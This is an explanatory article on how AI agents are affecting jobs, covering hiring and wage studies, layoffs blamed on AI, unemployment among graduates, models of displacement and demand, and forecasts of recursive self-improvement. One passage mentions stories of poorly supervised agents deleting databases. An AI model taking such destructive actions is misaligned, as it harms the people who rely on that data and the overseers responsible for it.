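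Statistics Canada, however, found no broad sign that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as you would expect if employers were cautious about hiring in general. But a general slump can't explain why occupations exposed to AI did worse than others in the US and France, and the Canadian result doesn't rule out the same gap in Canada.

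The studies disagree about pay. Borri and colleagues found that advertised salaries at exposed companies rose 0.6% over six months for each standard deviation of exposure, too little to distinguish from no change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment adjusted while base pay changed little. But *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment company Apollo, found lower wage growth and no detectable effect on employment. Across 321 occupations, real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in those where people use Claude heavily.

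The measures differ, so all three results could be right. Advertised salaries apply to new hires, while an occupation's average wage includes everyone already in it. A company that stops advertising junior jobs also raises the average salary in its remaining advertisements, even if no job pays more. Average advertised pay could therefore hold steady while pay for a given job fell.

### Layoffs that companies blamed on AI

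Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Fortune report from December 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count also relies on the companies' own explanations for the layoffs.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, examined three prominent cases and concluded that AI was not the real cause of any of them:

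- Block, which makes the payment app Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI allowed smaller teams. Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure, and a data scientist who quit said she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.
- Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April, and its chief executive mainly cited AI. An activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, and Snap had lost money every year since it went public in 2017. About 150 of the jobs were in its augmented reality division, whereas cuts due to AI would probably have fallen on programmers throughout the company.
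- Intuit, which sells accounting software, cut 3,000 jobs in May while announcing deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Journalists connected the two, but its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

The financial pressure at Block and Snap is good evidence that they would have cut jobs anyway. AI could still have affected how many jobs they cut, or whether they expected to refill them later. Narayanan and Kapoor say that every story of AI-driven layoffs among software engineers that they examined failed to hold up in a similar way.

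In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because that explanation is better received than financial trouble. Another survey, in Harvard Business Review, asked more than 1,000 executives around the world about staff cuts. In anticipation of AI, 21% had made large cuts and a further 39% had made smaller ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

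Narayanan and Kapoor take the gap as a sign that executives have fallen for misleading stories about AI. But someone laid off because her employer expects too much of AI has still lost her job partly because of AI. Such layoffs are evidence of what managers believe, not of whether an agent can do the work. They would also help explain why exposed companies in Borri and colleagues' study advertised fewer jobs of nearly every kind.

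Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that must notify it of large layoffs to tick a box if AI played a part. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked it, for layoffs covering 46 of about 25,000 affected workers, or 0.2%.

That figure is probably too low. An employer that ticks the box invites questions from the state, its staff and reporters, and gets nothing in return. Mentioning AI to investors, however, may raise its share price. Goldman's count could therefore include a layoff that New York's misses, and neither total is a reliable estimate of how many people agents replaced.

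In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 9% said AI had helped them win a promotion or advance. In a workforce of roughly 160 million, 3% would be nearly five million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count. But the 3% amounts to about 38 respondents, so a few careless answers would shift the result, and people who lose a job may not know why. Still, the survey can pick up losses that no company announced, such as when a freelancer's client stops calling.

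Klarna is the best-known company to have returned to hiring people after shifting work to AI, resuming recruitment for customer service in 2025. Its chatbot had taken over the work of 700 employees, but that figure describes the chatbot's workload, not the number of people dismissed. The company had largely stopped hiring in late 2023 and let its workforce shrink as people left.

Narayanan and Kapoor use Klarna to illustrate the risk of having to rehire after layoffs. Layoffs also require severance pay, damage morale, and remove employees who know how the company works, which Narayanan and Kapoor say is the knowledge needed to use AI well. A company that is unsure how well its agents will perform can avoid much of this by not replacing people who leave. It therefore has a reason to cut openings before laying people off, which is the pattern in the payroll data.

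### Has unemployment risen?

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. A year later, the company's economists had found no such effect. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he didn't expect AI to raise it noticeably over the next year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*).

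Anthropic's March study compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30% whose jobs had no measurable exposure. The gap had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The study used unemployment as its main outcome because it comes closest to measuring harm. Fewer advertisements for one job may be offset by openings in a related one, but an unemployed person wants work and hasn't found it. McCrory's July update, which used newer data, also found no worsening for exposed workers relative to the others, although he acknowledged that employers were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs.

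A rise in unemployment should appear first among new graduates. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the same household survey to follow people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. This group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared June to August 2026 with earlier summers. The rate had not jumped, or risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees.

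Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out. This added nearly two percentage points, but the rate was still not significantly higher than in previous summers. They found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely, the same pattern that makes the French figures hard to interpret.

These results are compatible with a 19% employment gap because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how many young people work in exposed occupations. A graduate who can't get a programming job may take one in a hospital or a shop, where she may earn less than she expected and use less of her training. Young people are also more worried than the unemployment rate would suggest. Among about 9,700 Claude users whom Anthropic surveyed in 2026, those early in their careers were the most concerned about losing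 their jobs, although frequent Claude users aren't typical workers.

A small effect could also be hidden in the unemployment figures. Anthropic estimated that its method could detect a rise of about one percentage point in the most exposed group compared with the unexposed one. The most exposed group is a quarter of American workers, or about 40 million people, so one point is roughly 400,000. If all 208,000 layoffs in Goldman's count had fallen on this group, and everyone laid off were still looking for work, the study would probably not have detected the effect.

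## Will the work that agents leave to people keep as many people employed?

Unemployment may have stayed low because employers still need people for the parts of a job that agents can't do, or because most employers have only begun to use agents. Only the first explanation could still hold as agents improve. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for it, using software engineering as their test case because agents are most capable there and few regulations slow adoption.

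### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor divide knowledge work into three layers. Deciding means framing a problem and specifying what to build. Executing means designing and writing it. Delivering means testing the result, fitting it into everything else, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. People move back and forth between the layers during a project, and all three require understanding the code and the business. Agents reduce the work of executing, but Narayanan and Kapoor think better models alone won't do the same for deciding and delivering.

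If the kettle shop wants its refund program to accept photographs, an agent can write the code in minutes. A person still has to decide which items qualify and what happens when two customers send the same photograph, and someone has to take responsibility for the losses if the rule proves easy to abuse.

Even before agents, developers spent much of their day on work other than coding. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper that summarizes earlier studies, in which coding took from 9% to 61% of developers' time. The paper also reports a survey of about 6,000 developers at Microsoft. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), they spent 15% of a typical day on coding, 14% on debugging, 8% on testing and 2% on documentation, and as much time in meetings as on coding. If agents made the coding instant and nothing else changed, a developer would get $1/0.85$, or 1.18, times as much done. If agents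 also did all the debugging, testing and documentation, a developer would get 1.64 times as much done.

Similarly, a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, found that agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, or 20%, according to Wladawsky-Berger. Releases are a rough measure, since one may contain a single fix or a hundred. The study found no increase in use of the resulting mobile apps.

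The outer layers may even have grown. Fortune (2026) described a slide Narayanan showed in July as two hamburgers, one for work before AI and one for work with it. The second has a much thinner patty and bigger buns. A month earlier, he and Kapoor wrote that the two ends were largely unchanged. Growth is plausible because more code gives people more to check. In one set of logs from open-source developers, only 44% of the code agents produced survived into the developers' saved work, and the developers asked for help understanding existing code more often than they asked for new code. They volunteered to be logged, so they may not be typical.

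People who mostly carry out other people's plans have done badly for a long time. US statistics count programmers, who mainly write code to someone else's specification, separately from software engineers. Programmers are paid much less than software engineers, and the number of programming jobs has been falling since well before agents appeared.

### Would better models change this?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use AI to make it too, so the decision gives no company an advantage. The value of human judgement then shifts to harder questions. They see no limit to this process, because software also keeps getting more complex. But the argument holds only if people remain better than AI at the harder questions, which is a prediction about what AI will be able to do.

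Their argument about delivery depends less on what AI can do. Today's models are so unreliable that a company would risk its existence by releasing critical code that nobody understood. Even if models became reliable, Narayanan and Kapoor say, societies could use norms, laws and policies to keep people accountable, as liability law already does in part. Whether the layer survives is therefore a political choice, and employers have a reason to oppose keeping it because human supervision is expensive.

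Narayanan and Kapoor reply that stories of badly supervised agents deleting databases attract attention because such carelessness is rare. But they also call the lack of data on poorly supervised agents in high-stakes work a critical gap, so their view that carelessness is rare is mostly an impression. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to be tempted to skip checks when doing so would mainly hurt other people.

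In an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan said that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely, while people will keep what economists call interstitial tasks. These lack a precise specification and may include working out what to do next. He thinks people are unlikely to hand them over because of "unknown unknowns".

Suppose 85% of a refund clerk's week consists of cases that fit a specification. If agents took over those cases, the remaining work of 100 clerks would fill 15 full-time jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who supervises and controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. But one crane operator moves what many labourers used to carry. Even if neither outer layer is ever automated, the work in them could employ far fewer people than today.

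### One reviewer for fifty agents

In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) argue that companies will cut jobs in this way. They say earlier studies assumed that machines take over tasks one at a time while a person still coordinates the rest. For example, a paralegal whose software drafts memos still decides which clause to research first. But an agent given the research goal can find the case law, draft the memo, check the citations and revise the style, so it also does the coordinating.

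Their main example is bookkeeping. If an agent can close the monthly books 80% as well as a person, and one reviewer can catch the errors of fifty agents, a company has little reason to keep its bookkeepers for the leftover work. It would do better to abolish the job and keep a small team for exceptions.

The exact ratio of agents to reviewers has a fairly small effect on how many jobs are lost. A reviewer who covers fifty agents in a 40-hour week can spend 48 minutes on each. If each agent's work took her four hours to check, she could cover only ten. A company that had replaced fifty bookkeepers with fifty agents would then need five reviewers instead of one, and 45 of the jobs would still be gone. Reviewing would employ nearly as many people as bookkeeping did only if the work took nearly as long to check as to do.

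Gupta and Kumar don't name a company that works this way, and the ratio plays no part in their calculations. Their other claims have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| One reviewer can cover fifty agents | Hypothetical example |
| 93% of 236 occupations reach "moderate" risk in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030, and none reach "high" | Model |
| New roles replace 50% to 80% of the jobs lost | Assumption, informed by earlier automation |
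| Exposure didn't predict which occupations grew between 2023 and 2024 | Measured |
| Employment fell 0.6% in exposed industries and rose 3.6% in health care in the year to spring 2025 | Measured |

The model gives each occupation a score,

$$\text{ATE} = \sum_t w_t \times \text{CAP}_t \times \text{COV}_t \times V$$

where $w_t$ is the importance of task $t$ in the occupation, $\text{CAP}_t$ is how well AI can do it, $\text{COV}_t$ is how far an agent can finish it without handing over to a person, and $V$ is how widely employers in the region have adopted agents. A score of 0.35 counts as moderate risk and 0.65 as high. Credit analysts in the Bay Area rise from 0.31 in 2025 to 0.47 in 2030. Only $V$ changes over time, so the whole increase comes from the adoption curve that Gupta and Kumar chose.

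That curve is uncertain. Its steepness is 0.85 for the Bay Area, but the same kind of curve fitted to advertisements for AI jobs has a steepness of 0.13. Those advertisements, however, reflect demand for AI specialists, not the use of agents. If the steepness is 0.40, the share of occupations at moderate risk in 2027 falls from 71% to 2.5%.

The scores for finishing work without a person come from keywords in task descriptions. For example, "negotiate" lowers a task's score by a quarter, but "consult" doesn't. Judges tie with credit analysts for the highest score, though Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that the score reflects what AI can do, not how likely anyone is to replace a judge.

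The measurements are mostly inconclusive too. The rank correlation between exposure and job growth was −0.04 across 296 pairs of occupation and region, practically zero. Gupta and Kumar think 2023 to 2024 was too early for agents to show an effect. The 2025 comparison shows a gap of 4.2 percentage points, but the less exposed group was only health care, which could have grown faster for reasons unrelated to AI. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that interest rates and a return to normal hiring after the pandemic may have contributed. Their model also predicts gradual change across many occupations, much milder than the abolition of jobs in their bookkeeping example.

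### How much more would customers buy?

If agents let one person do the work of two, employment still depends on how much more work customers want at a lower price. Suppose output per worker rises by a factor $a$ and the price falls in step, to $1/a$ of what it was. Economists describe how strongly buyers respond with the price elasticity of demand, $e$. An elasticity of 1.5 means roughly that a 1% fall in price raises sales by 1.5%. If $e$ is constant, sales rise by a factor of $a^e$. Each worker now produces $a$ times as much, so employment changes by

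$$\frac{a^e}{a} = a^{e-1}$$

When output per worker doubles, employment falls by 29% if $e$ is 0.5, stays the same if $e$ is 1, and rises by 41% if $e$ is 1.5.

Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software is highly elastic. They contrast it with farming, where machines destroyed most of the jobs because people can eat only so much more. The amount of software has grown a millionfold, a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code, and the number of American programmers has risen from almost none in 1950 to millions. People already use AI to make small, single-purpose programs that nobody would have paid for before.

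Demand for software has grown enormously, but this history doesn't show how much of the growth came from lower prices, since computers also became cheaper and spread into every industry. Recent figures are less encouraging. According to a paper by Federal Reserve economists that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, employment of American software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If employment grew 2% a year instead of 5%, for example, the country would have about 8% fewer engineers after three years. The paper doesn't count self-employment, so some of the missing engineers may have started businesses.

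Demand for refund clerks is probably much less elastic, because refunds are only a by-product of selling other things. Suppose handling refunds makes up 2% of the cost of a kettle. If agents halve that cost, the kettle becomes 1% cheaper. Even if that raised sales by 3%, a retailer with 100 clerks would have only 3% more refunds to handle and would need 52 clerks. Software engineers are better placed because their pay makes up much of the cost of software.

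Prices may not fall as much as costs, either. A company with little competition can keep part of the savings as profit. If output per worker doubles and the company passes on only half of the savings, the price falls by a quarter. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by 23%, whereas it would rise by 41% if the company passed on all the savings.

More software may also not mean more software engineers. Some people expect lawyers to build their own legal software, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor expect otherwise. They note that people made similar predictions about the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and argue that the main barrier is judgement, not syntax. But in the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, people outside software occupations reached verified success almost as often as software workers did.

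### What happens when agents do the whole job

The formula $a^{e-1}$ fails when $a$ gets very large. If $e$ is above 1, it predicts that employment keeps rising as each worker produces more, so employment would be highest when each sale needed almost no labour. The formula wrongly assumes that the price can fall forever. The labour cost of a sale can fall towards zero, but the customer still has to pay for the computing.

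Suppose, with invented numbers, that a piece of software costs $100 in wages without agents. With agents, it costs $10 in computing plus $100 divided by $a$ in wages, and the elasticity is 1.5. A company that starts with 100 sales and 100 workers would see this:

| Output per worker | Price | Sales | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | $100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 times | $60 | 215 | 108 |
| 5 times | $30 | 609 | 122 |
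| 10 times | $20 | 1,118 | 112 |
| 50 times | $12 | 2,406 | 48 |
| 1,000 times | $10.10 | 3,115 | 3 |

Employment first rises, because the price falls quickly and sales grow faster than output per worker. It peaks when output per worker has risen by a factor of $(e-1) \times 100/10$, which is 5 here. Employment then falls. As computing comes to make up most of the price, sales level off, while each sale takes less human work. If agents do the whole job, sales reach 3,162 and no one is employed to make them. Cheaper computing delays the fall but doesn't prevent it. If computing cost $1 per sale, the peak would come at a factor of 50.

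Automation can therefore add jobs to a profession for years and then eliminate nearly all of them, so rising employment of software engineers now wouldn't show that it will keep rising. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that output per worker can't rise 50-fold as long as people have to decide and deliver. The table shows how much their optimism about jobs depends on this limit.

### New tasks for people

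Laid-off workers can also find employment in new tasks. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, automation moves tasks from people to machines (displacement), while new tasks that people do better than machines bring labour back in (reinstatement). In Gupta and Kumar's simplified version, workers' share of income depends on the share of tasks that people do. Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks and agents take over 12. Twelve new tasks for people would bring their number back to 60, but restoring their 60% share would take 30, because the new tasks also add to the total.

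Gupta and Kumar list 17 new occupations that agents might create. They include people who monitor agents and investigate their failures, people who redesign work around agents, experienced paralegals or analysts who direct them, and compliance officers who answer for the agents' decisions. Most of these jobs don't require programming. A former paralegal who can spot a clause an agent invented is more useful in them than one who has retrained as a software engineer.

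The number of such jobs is a guess. In early 2026, the jobs website Indeed listed about 1,500 openings for "AI Reviewer" and 1,460 for "AI Workflow Designer" across the United States. For the San Francisco Bay Area alone, Gupta and Kumar consider scenarios in which 10% to 30% of 580,000 office workers lose their positions. They assume that new roles make up for 50% to 80% of the losses, which leaves the Bay Area between 12,000 and 87,000 jobs short. The shortfall follows from that assumption, so it isn't evidence that new tasks won't make up for the lost jobs.

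Agents also create work by starting things that people have to finish. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, has pointed out that executives can build a prototype with AI but can't see the 90% of the work needed to turn it into a product, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. If a company that used to finish all its prototypes now makes ten times as many and finishes a fifth of them, it has twice as much finishing to do. In MIT Sloan's article, Kellogg and Ramakrishnan advise managers to seek such growth deliberately, by using the time that agents save to develop new products, markets and jobs. But companies don't have to follow this advice, and one with a fixed number of refunds to process may prefer to cut its wage bill.

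New tasks keep people employed only if people do them. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that if AI does everything better than people, it will also do any new jobs it creates. Some customers will always want things made by a person, but theahura expects this market to stay tiny, like the trade in hand-carved souvenirs.

Whether people keep their jobs also depends on the cost of computing. If an hour of computing can earn $500 designing drugs or $30 handling refunds, its owner will use it for drugs and leave the refunds to a clerk, even if an agent would handle them better. But this protects the clerk only while computing is scarce. If an hour of computing falls to $2 and an agent does one and a half times as much as the clerk in that hour, she could in theory keep her job, but no employer will pay her more than $1.33 an hour for the same work, which is too little to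 live on.

The total number of jobs can also hold steady while many people lose theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents to help some engineers and hurt others, depending on their employer, location, seniority and ability to adapt. In *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, Srinivasa Desikan (2026) observes that the developers who benefit tend to be senior and to come from richer countries.

### When could agents do everything?

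Supporters of the decide, execute and deliver argument accept that it may not hold indefinitely. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July 2026 that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that makes better AI. Even then, he argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different.

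The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now thinks the discontinuity is close. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

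AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. AI could barely solve school competition problems in 2024, but it won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In autumn 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel acknowledges that AI has shown little ability to ask deep new questions. He thinks this matters less for AI research than for mathematics, because AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method works and can often find out by experiment. He also points to signs that AI already speeds up AI research, including METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as a year earlier.

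Patel's forecast doesn't depend on agents being good at most jobs now. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem can't work as his video editor. He and Narayanan largely agree about what AI can do at work today. But Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which might eliminate video editors' jobs.

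One objection is that researchers must first define what counts as progress, and that turning vague goals into reliable measures is most of the difficulty. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and that improvements found on one measure often carry over to others. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented for translation. Having such measures makes a feedback loop in AI research more plausible, but most jobs have no equivalent.

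Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a slower change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that such a loop will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures Project puts the chance at over 50%. Erdil doubts that better software alone can keep the loop going. With a roughly fixed supply of computing and real-world data, AI researchers would have to find a series of improvements, each making the next easier to find, and he doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to expect that. He still predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

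Someone who graduates at 22 in 2027 would be 25 at Patel's date and 35 at Erdil's. Narayanan said that people who expect AI to replace them within a few years might sensibly try to build wealth before their skills lose their value, as many in Silicon Valley are doing. He advises learning skills that complement AI instead, because people who chase money will have missed the best time to learn those skills if AI doesn't replace them that soon. But a graduate who follows his advice risks spending years on skills that agents acquire before she can earn much from them.
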